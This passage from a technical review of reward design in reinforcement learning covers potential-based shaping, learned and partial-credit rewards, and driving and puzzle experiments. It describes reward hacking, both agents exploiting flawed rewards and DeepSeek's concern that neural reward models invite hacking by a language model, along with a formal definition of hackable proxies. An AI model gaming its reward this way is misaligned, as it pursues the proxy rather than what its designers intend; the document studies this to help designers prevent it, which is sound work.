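| Reaches the goal | 0.9 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Loops forever | 0 | 2 | 5.26 |

The plain bonus makes looping the best policy because the agent loses no reward when it steps back. Giving the bonus only once prevents this, but as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out, it can still change which behaviour is best. If a landmark gives 1 point on the first step but visiting it delays the goal from the second step to the fourth, the detour earns $1+0.73=1.73$, while the direct route earns 0.9.

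Ng and colleagues also prove that, apart from rescaling the reward, any change that lacks this form can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. A designer who knows the environment well may still find other terms that are safe to add.

When episodes end, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ no longer fades away and can change which behavior scores best. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the standard solution, which is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. Suppose the designer in the example uses 100 minus the distance as the potential and forgets to do this. The agent can reach the goal in two steps or end the episode after one step in a dead end at a distance of 1. The dead end now scores higher, at −8.9 compared with −16.1 for the goal. With a potential of zero at both endings, the goal scores −97.1 and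 the dead end −98, which restores the goal's correct lead of 0.9.

The designer may also change the potential during training. The sum still cancels if each step's reward uses the old potential for the situation the agent leaves and the new potential for the situation it enters.

### Why safe shaping may not speed up learning

The proof compares policies' returns, so it doesn't establish how fast an agent will find a good policy. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily.

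Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows what the shaping does in Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimated returns, called Q-values, for each action in each situation. After an action, the algorithm moves its estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. With shaping, the error that it corrects is

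$$r+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

An agent without shaping has the same error if every entry in its table starts higher by $\Phi(s)$. Given the same experience, both agents make the same updates. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if those probabilities depend only on differences between the Q-values in a situation. Potential-based shaping therefore gives this kind of agent a different starting guess, which may be better or worse than the original.

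Potential-based shaping also leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. It changes the return from any step onwards by $-\Phi(s_t)$, which depends only on the current state and so acts as a baseline. With exact gradients, an agent would therefore stay in a flat region just as long with shaping as without it. A good potential can still reduce the noise in sampled gradients, and it can help while a value network is inaccurate.

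GRPO loses even this benefit if it compares only total undiscounted rewards. All answers to a prompt start from the same state, so the shaping adds the same amount to each answer's total reward, and subtracting the group's average removes it.

Individual shaping rewards can also mislead an agent that hasn't yet learned how they cancel. In the distance example, with $\gamma=0.9$, an agent 20 steps from the goal earns 2.9 for a step closer, 2 for standing still and 1.1 for a step back. If its Q-values all start at zero, whichever action it tries first will look better than the untried ones, so an agent that first steps back may keep doing so.

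*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) derives when the first updates raise the values of helpful moves and lower those of harmful ones. If every Q-value starts at $Q_0$, the total reward should be above $(1-\gamma)Q_0$ for a helpful move and below it for a harmful one. The paper proposes adding a constant to the potential to meet this condition without changing the initial Q-values. Adding 20 in the example changes the three rewards to 0.9, 0 and −0.9. But ten steps from the goal, a step closer now earns −0.1. With this discount factor, a constant of $c$ gives steps forward and back the right signs only at distances within nine steps of $c$.

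Even an ideal potential can fail to help. Müller and Kudenko used the optimal value function as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid, so the best actions earned zero reward and all others earned less. With Q-values starting at −1 or 1, the agent had not converged after 100,000 steps. Starting at 0 worked much better, but performance still took a while to settle because untried actions looked as good as the correct ones. They reason that the best starting value is slightly below zero, because a correct action then stands out as soon as the agent tries it.

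The guarantee is still useful when a designer isn't sure how heavily to weight a hint. In tests on a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* finds that potential-based terms barely sped up learning, but the choice of weight affected results much less than it did with ordinary shaping terms.

### Rewards that compensate for an agent's limits

Potential-based shaping deliberately keeps the same best policy. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, drop this requirement and ask which reward makes a particular agent do best by the designer's measure. For an agent $A$ and a set of candidate rewards $\mathcal R$, the optimal reward is

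$$r^*=\arg\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\mathbb E_{E\sim P}\,\mathbb E_{h\sim\langle A(r),E\rangle}\bigl[F(h)\bigr]$$

Here $E$ is an environment drawn from a distribution $P$, $h$ is everything that happens while the agent learns in $E$ using reward $r$, and $F$ is the designer's score for that history. If $\mathcal R$ includes the designer's own reward, the optimal reward can't do worse than the designer's.

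In one experiment, an agent lived for 10,000 steps in a small grid with two boxes. It scored a point for each meal, and to eat, it had to open a closed box and take the food at once, before it escaped. An open box stayed open for ten steps on average. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one rewarded eating and, to a lesser extent, opening boxes. With it, the agent ate more over its lifetime than with the best reward function for eating alone. It ran back and forth between the boxes, whereas an agent rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one of them.

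Some of the other rewards made the agent open boxes even more often, but then it neglected to eat. The experiment is mostly about learning speed, since Q-learning with a suitable learning rate can eventually find the best policy in this environment.

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) studied limits that more training doesn't remove. The agent was a simulated bird in a grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and when the bird ate it, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The bird learned a model of its environment and planned up to $d$ steps ahead, but finding the worm could require planning eight steps ahead.

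The designer wanted as many worms eaten as possible. The alternative rewards combined a payment for eating with a payment for taking an action the bird hadn't recently taken in that location. The second term was

$$1-\frac1c$$

where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took that action there. It rises from 0 towards 1 as the action becomes less recent, so a bird that can't see far enough ahead to plan a route to the worm still searches systematically.

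With no planning, the bird acted randomly and the reward made no difference. With eight or more steps of planning, rewarding the bird only for worms was optimal. In between, the best combined reward helped a lot, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning.

In three further experiments, the bird could plan without limit but had a faulty picture of its environment. The table shows the average number of worms it ate per step.

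| Difficulty | Random actions | Reward for worms only | Best reward found | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bird can't see worms from a distance | 0.0060 | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| Two squares in a dark room look identical | 0.0044 | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| A fan blows the bird away from the worm | 0.0018 | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

In the first row, the bird could not remember which corridors it had checked. When it was rewarded only for eating worms, it did about 700 times worse than a bird moving at random, probably because it kept repeating plans that had failed. The best reward gave the recency term almost seven times the weight of eating. Even with that reward, the bird did considerably worse than the reference agent, which could remember where it had looked.

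In the dark room, a bird rewarded only for worms kept entering and leaving on the same side, expecting to come out on the other side sooner or later. The best reward included a penalty for places where the bird's model made errors and a small bonus for rarely tried actions, so the bird took the long way round. (The reference agent in the last two rows is the best one that avoids the trouble spot.)

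These averages cover 200,000 steps, so the gains are in the birds' sustained performance. They show that a different reward can raise an agent's performance ceiling when it steers the agent around a fixed limit. But the tasks are tiny, and the researchers designed most of them to expose particular weaknesses. A large network trained with PPO also has limits, but nobody has shown that the same reward terms would help it get around them.

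A reward that is free to take any form can compensate for almost anything. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, prove that a suitable reward can overcome an arbitrarily bad model of the environment. Let $C(o,a)$ be any score for taking action $a$ after observing $o$. If $T(o'\mid o,a)$ is the agent's model of what it will observe next, then the reward

$$R(o,a)=C(o,a)-\gamma\sum_{o'}T(o'\mid o,a)\max_{a'}C(o',a')$$

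makes an agent that plans with this model value its actions exactly according to $C$. The subtracted part cancels the future value that the model wrongly predicts.

However, this reward may need a separate entry for every pair of observation and action, and someone has to know which actions deserve high scores. Using it moves the hard part of the problem from the agent to the reward. The researchers' algorithm has to learn the entries during the agent's lifetime, using the same kind of gradient that normally trains a policy.

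### How a hint reduces the search

Other theoretical work measures how much exploration a hint can save. Gupta and colleagues start from an algorithm that learns a model of its environment, explores with novelty bonuses, and is designed to overestimate the value of anything it hasn't explored. Without a hint, such an algorithm may have to explore the whole environment.

The hint is a rough guess $\tilde V(s)$ at the optimal value $V^*(s)$ of each situation. The guess may be too low, but only by a known factor $\beta$:

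$$V^*(s)\le\beta\,\tilde V(s)$$

The modified algorithm scales its bonuses according to the guess and caps its estimate of a situation's value at $\beta\tilde V(s)$. Suppose an agent stands at a fork in a maze where the right path is worth 0.8 and the guess for the left path is 0.3. If $\beta=1.5$, the left path can't be worth more than 0.45, so the agent can soon ignore everything beyond it. If $\beta=3$, the left path might be worth 0.9, so the agent has to explore it.

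Gupta and colleagues prove a bound on regret, the agent's total shortfall from the best policy over all its episodes. The main part of the bound grows with the number of situations that the hint can't rule out, which may be far smaller than the total number. Up to constants and logarithms, the number of times the agent still tries an action that the hint can rule out is at most

$$\frac{\beta^2\,\tilde V_{\max}^2}{\Delta^2}$$

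where $\tilde V_{\max}$ is the largest guess and $\Delta$ is the gap between the situation's true value and the upper limit for that action. Here the gap is 0.35 when $\beta=1.5$. A gap a tenth as large would take a hundred times as many attempts.

In simulated mazes, the hint helped most when the agent started in the middle of a long corridor with the goal on one side, because the agent could skip the other half. It helped less when the agent started at one end and had to go the same way with or without it. Capping the value estimates usually contributed more than scaling the bonuses. Small errors in the guess did little harm, but large ones noticeably slowed learning when only a few paths led to the goal.

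These results are about how fast the algorithm learns, since its bonuses fade with experience and it approaches the same final performance as the original. The algorithm uses the hint inside its calculations, so the theorem doesn't cover the usual practice of adding a hand-written term to the reward and running PPO. The theorem does explain why a detailed hint can beat general exploration, which has to search regions the designer already knows are useless.

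### Rewards for gaining information

An action can be valuable because of what the agent learns from it, even if it earns nothing. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, analyse such cases with a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, a model in which the agent doesn't know which environment it is in. Its situation consists of both its physical state $s$ and its history $h$, meaning everything it has observed so far. They split the value of that combined situation into two parts:

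$$V(s,h)=\bigl[V(s,h)-V(s,h_0)\bigr]+V(s,h_0)$$

Here $h_0$ is the initial history. The part in brackets is the value of information, the extra return an ideal agent could earn from this state because of what it has learned. The other part is the value of opportunity, the return the agent could expect from this state if it had learned nothing.

Many extra rewards approximate one of these parts. Novelty bonuses approximate information, and a reward for being close to the goal approximates opportunity. These rewards mislead the agent when the approximation is poor. For example, an agent rewarded for surprising observations may watch a television that flips randomly between channels because each picture is unpredictable, even though none of them helps it earn more reward from the task.

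If the potential depends on the history as well as the physical state, shaping can reward information without changing which way of learning is best. Lidayan and colleagues tested this by training an agent to learn quickly across many small gambling problems. Each problem had two arms, one paying out 90% of the time and the other 10%. The agent had ten pulls to work out which arm was better. An extra reward for pulling the first arm that had paid out made the agent stick with that arm even when it was the bad one. Using the number of such pulls as a potential instead helped the agent learn sooner and still reach the best strategy.

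That guarantee applies to an agent's whole learning process. For the policy an agent ends up with in an ordinary task, they prove a weaker result that requires the potential to be bounded and never to decrease during training. Such a potential can rise only by a limited amount, so the extra reward it can add eventually becomes negligible.

They tried three extra rewards in MountainCar, using the version with a penalty of 1 for every step before the goal.

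| Extra reward | Result with PPO |
|---|---|
| Current distance from the bottom of the valley | The car avoids the goal to keep collecting the reward |
| The same distance, used as a potential | The best policy is unchanged, but learning is no faster |
| Greatest distance so far in training (smoothed), used as a potential | The car learns to reach the goal sooner |

The second version probably failed because the car lost its shaping reward each time it rolled back, which it has to do to build up speed. The third doesn't penalise rolling back, because the record stays the same.

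Guaranteeing that a bonus won't change the optimal policy doesn't always help exploration. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards, to test several earlier methods for adding this guarantee to any bonus. None of them beat an ordinary novelty bonus without the guarantee. One method takes back all of an episode's bonuses on its last step, which may be hard to learn from when episodes are long.

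Their own method changes a bonus only when the agent's value estimates imply that the bonus would change which action is best, and it did better than the ordinary bonus. They also prove that some safe rewards can't be written as differences in potential. This is compatible with Ng and colleagues' converse, because the converse concerns rewards that have to be safe in every environment, while the new method uses value estimates for a particular one.

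### Whether the theory favours simpler rewards

None of these results implies that a reward with fewer terms works better. In the optimal reward problem, adding complex candidates to a set of simple ones can raise the best achievable score but cannot lower it. The winning rewards in the experiments were also more complicated than the designer's own. The best reward in the box experiment used seven different values for combinations of hunger and open boxes, while the best reward based only on eating used two.

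Removing a potential-based term can make learning faster or slower, but it can't raise the level a perfect optimiser would reach. Removing a term that isn't potential-based can move the best policy closer to the designer's goal or further from it. Deleting the bonus for approaching the goal would help the looping agent in the first example, but making the bonus potential-based would also solve the problem.

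Simple rewards are easier to tune when the designer has to search for the right weights. With five candidate values for each weight, three weights have 125 combinations and ten have almost 9.8 million, and testing each combination may require a full training run. The search need not be very fine, though. Sorg and colleagues found that the best weights for the dark room also worked well in the task with the fan, and that a rounded version of those weights did well in both.

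## Experiments comparing simple and complex rewards

The theory favours neither simple nor complex rewards, so a designer has to look at experiments that train the same agent with each. Jaeger and colleagues ran one of the most direct comparisons with their simulated car. The simple reward did better, but only with larger batches of data, and most of the improvement came later, when they scaled up the training.

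### Two rewards for the same car

The complex reward was Roach's sum of points for speed, position and heading. The car earns the most by copying the hand-written rules behind those terms, even where the rules are poor. It can also earn points from some terms while ignoring the others.

The simple reward was the one for route completion. At step $t$ it is

$$r_t=RC_t\prod_i p_{i,t}-T$$

Here $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route covered in that step, and each $p_{i,t}$ is the factor for one soft rule, which equals 1 while the car obeys that rule. The one-point penalty $T$ applies when the car crashes or runs a red light.

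Suppose the car covers 0.05% of the route in one step while driving 2 km/h over the limit and heading for a collision within a second. The speeding factor falls from 1 to 0 over the first 8 km/h above the limit, so here it is 0.75. The collision-course factor is 0.5. The car earns 0.05 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.019 points instead of 0.05.

Multiplying the factors removes the trade-offs. A parked car covers none of the route, so it earns no reward, however well it obeys the other rules. With Roach's summed reward, after roughly 2 million training steps, one agent had learned to wait at green lights. Many agents later stopped doing this, but one fully trained car still slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second as it approached a green light, then sped up to 5 after passing it.

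The route-completion reward still has many parts. Six events end the episode: a collision, leaving the road, running a red light, running a stop sign, straying more than 30 metres from the route, and standing still for more than 90 seconds. Five soft rules cover wrong-way driving, lane position, speeding, collision courses and comfort, and comfort alone has six thresholds. Designers also have to choose how long each penalty lasts. In CARLA, being on a collision course halves the car's reward for the next 500 steps, or 50 seconds.

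### How batch size reversed the result

Jaeger and colleagues trained the car with each reward, using two minibatch sizes. The table shows average driving scores over five training runs, with standard deviations.

| Reward | Minibatch of 256 | Minibatch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| Route completion | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With small minibatches, agents trained with the complex reward scored 13 points higher than those trained with the simple one. Earlier studies likewise found that a car learned too little from simple rewards once there was other traffic on the road. With large minibatches, the Roach agent stayed parked on many routes, where it still earned reward for its position and heading. By the end of training it had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer.

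With each reward at its better minibatch size, the simple reward scores 38 and the complex one 34. The standard error of that difference is about 3.4 points, so chance could easily explain it. At this scale, the experiment shows that the better reward depends on the batch size, but not that the simple reward has a higher ceiling.

Jaeger and colleagues suggest that large minibatches reduce the noise that would otherwise help the agent escape a local optimum, meaning behaviour that beats every small variation on it. Another possible explanation is that the Roach agent ran out of updates while it was still learning to drive. To enlarge the minibatches, they collected four times as much driving data before each round of updates but kept the number of gradient steps per round the same. Over 10 million steps of driving, this gives about 39,000 gradient steps instead of 156,000.

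This differs from the method of Beukman and colleagues, which adds minibatches instead of enlarging them. They found that enlarging small minibatches without raising the learning rate hurt performance, and Jaeger and colleagues' listed settings use the same initial learning rate throughout. But the cut in updates can't fully explain the Roach agent's result, because the agent with the simple reward had the same cut and improved by 17 points. Training the Roach agent for four times as long, or with more minibatches of the original size, would help separate the two explanations.

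### What scaling added

The final agent scored 64, compared with 22 for Roach in its original setup, but Jaeger and colleagues had changed much more than the reward.

| Training setup | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Roach reward, Roach's original PPO settings | 22 ± 14 |
| Roach reward, PPO settings from Atari games, average action | 34 ± 7 |
| Route-completion reward, minibatch of 1,024 | 38 ± 3 |
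| The same, with small changes to the network and training | 41 ± 2 |
| The same, with a wider view and less route guidance | 31 ± 7 |
| The same, with 300 million steps instead of 10 million and a minibatch of 16,384 | 64 ± 2 |

Better PPO settings, and using the average of the policy's action distribution when driving, improved the Roach agent by 12 points with no change to its reward. Scaling up added 33 points, far more than any other step. A wider view made the task harder at first, but the car needed it to see fast traffic in time, and preliminary tests had suggested that the agent could not score above 50 without it.

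Part of the gain from scaling came from the simple reward, because collecting data in many simulators at once is efficient only with large batches, and training with the Roach reward failed when the batch size increased. But Jaeger and colleagues report no run with the Roach reward at 300 million steps, so how much the simple reward contributed is unknown.

The agent also scored below PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner that reached 73. PDM-Lite receives the type and details of each dangerous situation from the simulator in advance, an advantage a real car would lack. It also drove more slowly, averaging 12.5 km/h compared with the agent's 16.4.

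### Where adding terms helped the car

Jaeger and colleagues had to add a term to the simple reward for nuPlan, the simulator that replays real traffic. Episodes in nuPlan always last 15 seconds, so a car that finished its route early could earn no more reward and had no incentive to avoid a crash. In training, such agents drove aggressively. The added term is a constant bonus for surviving each step, which supplies up to 60 of the 100 points available in an episode.

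They then added the reward terms instead of multiplying them, weighting progress, safe distance, speed and comfort 5:5:4:2, as nuPlan's score does. With this reward and twice as much training data, the score rose from 91.3 to 93.9 in replayed traffic and from 90.6 to 93.1 in traffic that reacts to the car. Some of this gain may come from the extra data.

In preliminary tests, the same kind of summed reward made the car drive worse in CARLA, because a stationary car gets the maximum score for speed, comfort and safe distance. A nuPlan episode starts with the car already moving at the human driver's speed, and replayed traffic may hit it if it stops. The agent therefore learns early that driving earns more reward than stopping, so this flaw in the reward can be harmless in environments like nuPlan, where the agent rarely settles on standing still.

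Complex rewards can also scale. In GIGAFLOW, another team's driving system, a single policy was trained on many random weightings of the reward terms. The policy received the weights as an input, so the designers could pick a good weighting after training. Jaeger and colleagues report that GIGAFLOW scored 93.8 in reactive traffic, slightly above their own system's 93.1. GIGAFLOW trained for a trillion steps and their system for a billion, but GIGAFLOW's simulator was fast enough that both needed similar amounts of computing.

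### Success-only rewards and partial credit

Many designers face the narrower choice of whether to reward only complete success or also give partial credit. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* by training a 5-billion-parameter video generator to solve puzzles. The model receives a picture of the puzzle and generates a video of the solution, which a program checks.

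The puzzles included mazes and FlowFree, in which the player joins pairs of coloured dots with paths that fill a grid without crossing. The partial-credit reward for a maze multiplies a score for connecting start and finish by a score for staying out of the walls. For FlowFree, it is a weighted sum of four scores, including one for how much of the grid the paths cover.

| Training | Mazes solved | FlowFree puzzles solved |
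|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 66.1% | 2.4% |
| Success-only reward, 1,000 steps | 72.9% | 2.5% |
| Partial credit | 72.2% | 7.9% |

The two rewards did equally well on mazes, since the 0.7-point gap between them is within the sampling error for 1,000 test puzzles. On FlowFree, only the partial-credit reward helped. Extra training alone doesn't explain the gain, because five more passes of supervised training on correct solutions left the model at 2.5%.

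Training used a version of GRPO with groups of 16 videos. If all the puzzles were equally hard, a success rate of 2.4% would leave about 68% of groups with no success. The remaining groups should still have provided a training signal, so the model's successes were probably concentrated on a few easy puzzles. Even with partial credit, the model failed on 92% of FlowFree puzzles.

How two rewards compare can also depend on the model. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR*, removed two to eight paragraphs from long documents and trained language models to put them back in order. One reward gave a point only for a perfect order. The other also gave partial credit based on the share of paragraphs in the right place, provided the answer used each removed paragraph exactly once.

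They then tested the models on RULER, a benchmark for working with long texts. The rewards gave similar results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M did significantly worse with the all-or-nothing reward. Xiao and colleagues suspect that rare successes made its training unstable, though they did not test this.

Full success quickly becomes rare as the number of missing paragraphs grows. With two missing, a valid answer is either completely right or completely wrong, so the two rewards are the same and a random guess succeeds half the time. With eight, a random order is perfect only once in 40,320 attempts, but it still puts one paragraph in the right place on average. Training started with two missing paragraphs and worked up to eight, which probably helped the models learn from the all-or-nothing reward.

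In robotics, *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Oppliger, Stifter et al., 2026) trained an agent to turn a crystal until it lined up with an X-ray beam. The agent saw only the pattern of spots the X-rays made. The dense reward gave points for every reduction in the angle to the target, plus 100 for reaching it. The sparse version replaced the points for progress with a penalty of 1 per step. The agent learned more slowly with the sparse reward but reached the same final performance.

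This comparison used simulated cubic crystals. Their symmetry gives them several equivalent targets, and coming within five degrees of any of them counts as success, so an untrained agent has a fair chance of finding one. The learning algorithm also stored and reused past experience, which lets an agent learn more from each early success. The result is therefore weak evidence about tasks where the first success is very unlikely.

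Partial credit can also teach the wrong thing, such as the valid but incorrect Q programs in Agashe and colleagues' experiment.

### Rule-based rewards for reasoning models

DeepSeek's 2025 report on its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gives practical reasons for using a simple reward. To train an early version, R1-Zero, the company used rules that checked whether the final answer was correct and whether the response had the required format. It avoided neural reward models because it found they could lead to reward hacking in large-scale training. Retraining them would also take extra computing power and complicate the process.

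These reasons come from experience, not a controlled comparison, and they apply only where a program can recognise a correct answer. For general requests, such as writing or advice, DeepSeek still used reward models to train the final version of R1. It also added a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language, which made the text easier to read but slightly lowered performance. The extra term was still reasonable, because readability was part of what the company wanted.

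### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

Some of the best results for complex rewards come from automated search. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues had GPT-4 write reward functions as code for 29 simulated tasks, mostly in robotics. They trained an agent with each candidate, gave the results back to GPT-4 and asked for improvements. The final rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of the tasks.

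This is good evidence that hand-written rewards can be improved, but it doesn't show that complexity helps. The hand-written rewards and those found by the search were both typically dense, with several terms. The search also tried many rewards for each task and selected those that performed best in one particular training setup.

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) uses a small grid world where an agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and food and water are in different corners. The task metric gives 1 for every step on which the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise. A reward function in this world is four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, so the task metric is itself a possible reward function.

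Booth and colleagues tried 5,196 reward functions with Q-learning and ranked them by the points the agent scored over all of training. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked them again. The rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Ignoring ties, any two rewards kept the same order from one setting to another only 52% to 56% of the time.

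One reward function averaged about 94,300 points with a discount of 0.8 but only 12,600 with a discount of 0.99. Changing the algorithm could have an even larger effect. Another reward averaged about 139,000 points with DDQN, a version of Q-learning that uses neural networks, and 15,000 with A2C, a policy gradient method.

In a test of 107 reward functions written by experts, the plain task metric was the best reward for PPO and A2C, but other rewards did better for the two kinds of Q-learning. The scores count points from the start of training, so they favor fast learning and are weak evidence of where performance levels off. They also come from a single toy problem.

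The 107 rewards came from a study in which 30 people with reinforcement learning experience had an hour to train the best agent they could. All but one participant added hints to the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain metric. More than half ended up with a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least some positions of the food and water.

Most participants had set the four numbers by ranking how good each situation was, without considering how rewards add up. One participant assigned 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty and −1 to being both. With this reward function, the best policy was to stay at the water and drink forever, since each step there gave a reward of 0.3 and a trip to the food risked a long walk back with negative rewards.

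Booth and colleagues also looked at 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layouts. For 15 of them (68%), a reward they had discarded did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a loose test of overfitting, because that algorithm didn't have to be the one the participant was using. Still, the rankings make it risky to call a reward good without specifying the algorithm. Jaeger and colleagues likewise expect their own reward, which they tested only with PPO, to be harder for algorithms based on Q-learning.

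### Starting simple and adding terms later

A designer who needs every term can still begin without some of them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* tests a reward curriculum with two stages. The full reward is

$$r=r_{\text{base}}+w\,r_{\text{aux}}$$

where $r_{\text{base}}$ covers the task, $r_{\text{aux}}$ covers how the agent should behave while doing it, and $w$ sets the balance. The agent trains on $r_{\text{base}}$ alone until its policy makes good use of its value estimates, then switches to the full reward. It stores both rewards for every step, so it can reuse its earlier experience after the switch.

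The researchers tested the curriculum on 15 simulated control tasks with an added penalty for large movements. It matched or beat training on the full reward in almost every case. It helped most on tasks such as running, where some agents trained with the penalty from the start never learned to run and earned most of their reward by keeping their movements small. It made little difference to balancing a pole, which needs only small movements. It didn't help on tasks that the agent couldn't learn even with the base reward.

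They also trained a wheeled robot to reach a goal while driving smoothly, at a set speed and close to a planned path. With ordinary training, the robot reached the goal less often as the weight on these extra reward terms grew. With the curriculum, one of the two algorithms kept a high success rate at every weight.

The agents that started with the simple reward ended up earning more of the full reward. This means that ordinary training had stopped at a worse compromise between the terms than training from a different starting point could reach. A further test supports this explanation, because resetting the network at the switch to the full reward made performance much worse on three of the control tasks, so the skill learned in the first stage was important. Switching gradually instead of all at once made little difference to the wheeled robot.

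These results come from four runs per setting, and other researchers have had less success. In a study of self-driving trucks that the paper cites, Pathare and colleagues added reward terms in three stages and found the curriculum largely ineffective.

### When each kind of reward did better

The number of terms in the reward predicts these results poorly. The agent's chance of success at the start of training and its opportunities to earn reward without doing the task predict them better.

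| Condition | Reward that did better | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent already succeeds fairly often | Neither, or dense only at first | Mazes, cubic crystals |
| The agent almost never succeeds | Partial credit | FlowFree |
| Inactivity earns points | Fewer terms, at least at first | Running with a movement penalty |
| The environment keeps the agent active | A sum matched to the metric | Driving in nuPlan |
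| Small batches and little data | Dense hints | Roach with a minibatch of 256 |
| Large batches | Route completion with multiplied penalties | Driving in CARLA |

Each row is based on only one or two experiments, and the last two rows may depend on how Jaeger and colleagues enlarged their batches. The nuPlan result also involved twice as much data.

None of these experiments switched an agent that had stalled on a complex reward to a simpler one. Jaeger and colleagues compared separate training runs, and the curriculum moved from simple to complex rewards. An agent that has settled into a habit such as standing still may explore too little to benefit from a new reward, so the evidence better supports restarting training with the simpler reward than switching partway through.

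## When a simpler reward can stand in for the intended goal

A simpler reward, or proxy, can help an agent get past a plateau but may also lead it to pursue the wrong goal. The designer therefore needs to know whether the proxy can safely replace the true reward, which captures what the designer wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) propose a strict test in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Because nobody can predict which policies training will pass through, they require that no change of policy can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return.

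### Hackable pairs and simplifications

Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and earns a fixed reward for each room it cleans.

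| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy reward | Where the proxy picks the worse option |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | Nowhere |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | The attic over the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | Nowhere |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | The attic and bedroom over the kitchen |

When all three rooms are equally valuable, the proxy can leave out the kitchen, because the kitchen is worth no more than either of the other rooms. It can't also leave out the bedroom, because the bedroom and kitchen together are worth more than the attic. A proxy that gives the same reward for every room is safe only if no single room is worth more than the other two combined.

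Skalse and colleagues define a simplification as an unhackable proxy that only removes distinctions. It gives equal returns to some policies that the true reward ranks differently, but it never separates policies that the true reward ties. For example, if the true rewards for three rooms are 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for every room is a simplification. If the true reward is 1 for every room, a proxy that ignores the kitchen is unhackable but isn't a simplification, because it ranks the attic above the kitchen when the true reward ranks them equally.

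### Why randomness makes almost every proxy hackable

The table assumes that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Policy gradient methods train policies that choose actions at random, and a proxy that never reverses the true ranking in the all-or-nothing case can reverse it for these policies. Suppose the true rewards for the three rooms are 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy gives 1 per room. A robot that cleans only the kitchen, and does so 90% of the time, has an average true reward of 1.8 and an average proxy reward of 0.9. A robot that always cleans just the attic gets 1 on both, so the proxy ranks it higher even though its true reward is lower.

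Skalse and colleagues prove that, in every finite environment, a pair of rewards is unhackable over all stochastic policies only if the two rank all policies identically or one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return.

The proof is short if the agent can toss a coin at the start of an episode and remember the result. An unhackable, non-trivial pair must share a best policy and a worst one, so both rewards can be scaled to give the worst policy 0 and the best policy 1. Suppose some other policy scores 0.4 on the proxy and 0.6 on the true reward. An agent that plays the best policy on heads and the worst on tails scores 0.5 on both. Switching from the other policy to this agent raises the proxy return and lowers the true one, so the pair is hackable. An unhackable pair must therefore give every policy the same scaled score under both rewards. A longer argument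 covers ordinary policies, which can't remember a coin toss.

Considering only policies that are close to optimal doesn't help, and neither does considering only policies that are nearly deterministic.

A designer can still safely shorten a reward, for example by deleting a potential-based shaping term, if the short version ranks every policy the same way. The theorem rules out any proxy, however many terms it has, that doesn't reflect real differences between policies.

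### Finite sets of policies

The result is weaker for a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones in a finite environment. If at least two of them behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. The proof gradually changes the true reward into one that reverses the order of two policies. Just before the first pair of policies swaps places, the two tie, and the reward at that point is an unhackable proxy.

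But the designer can't freely choose which differences to ignore. In another of Skalse and colleagues' examples, an agent moves between two rooms, A and B. It starts in either with equal probability, and the discount is 0.5. It has four deterministic policies: always go to A, stay put, always go to B, or switch rooms at every step. Working out how often each policy takes each action shows that, for any reward function,

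$$J_{\text{A}}+J_{\text{B}}=1.5\,J_{\text{stay}}+0.5\,J_{\text{switch}}$$

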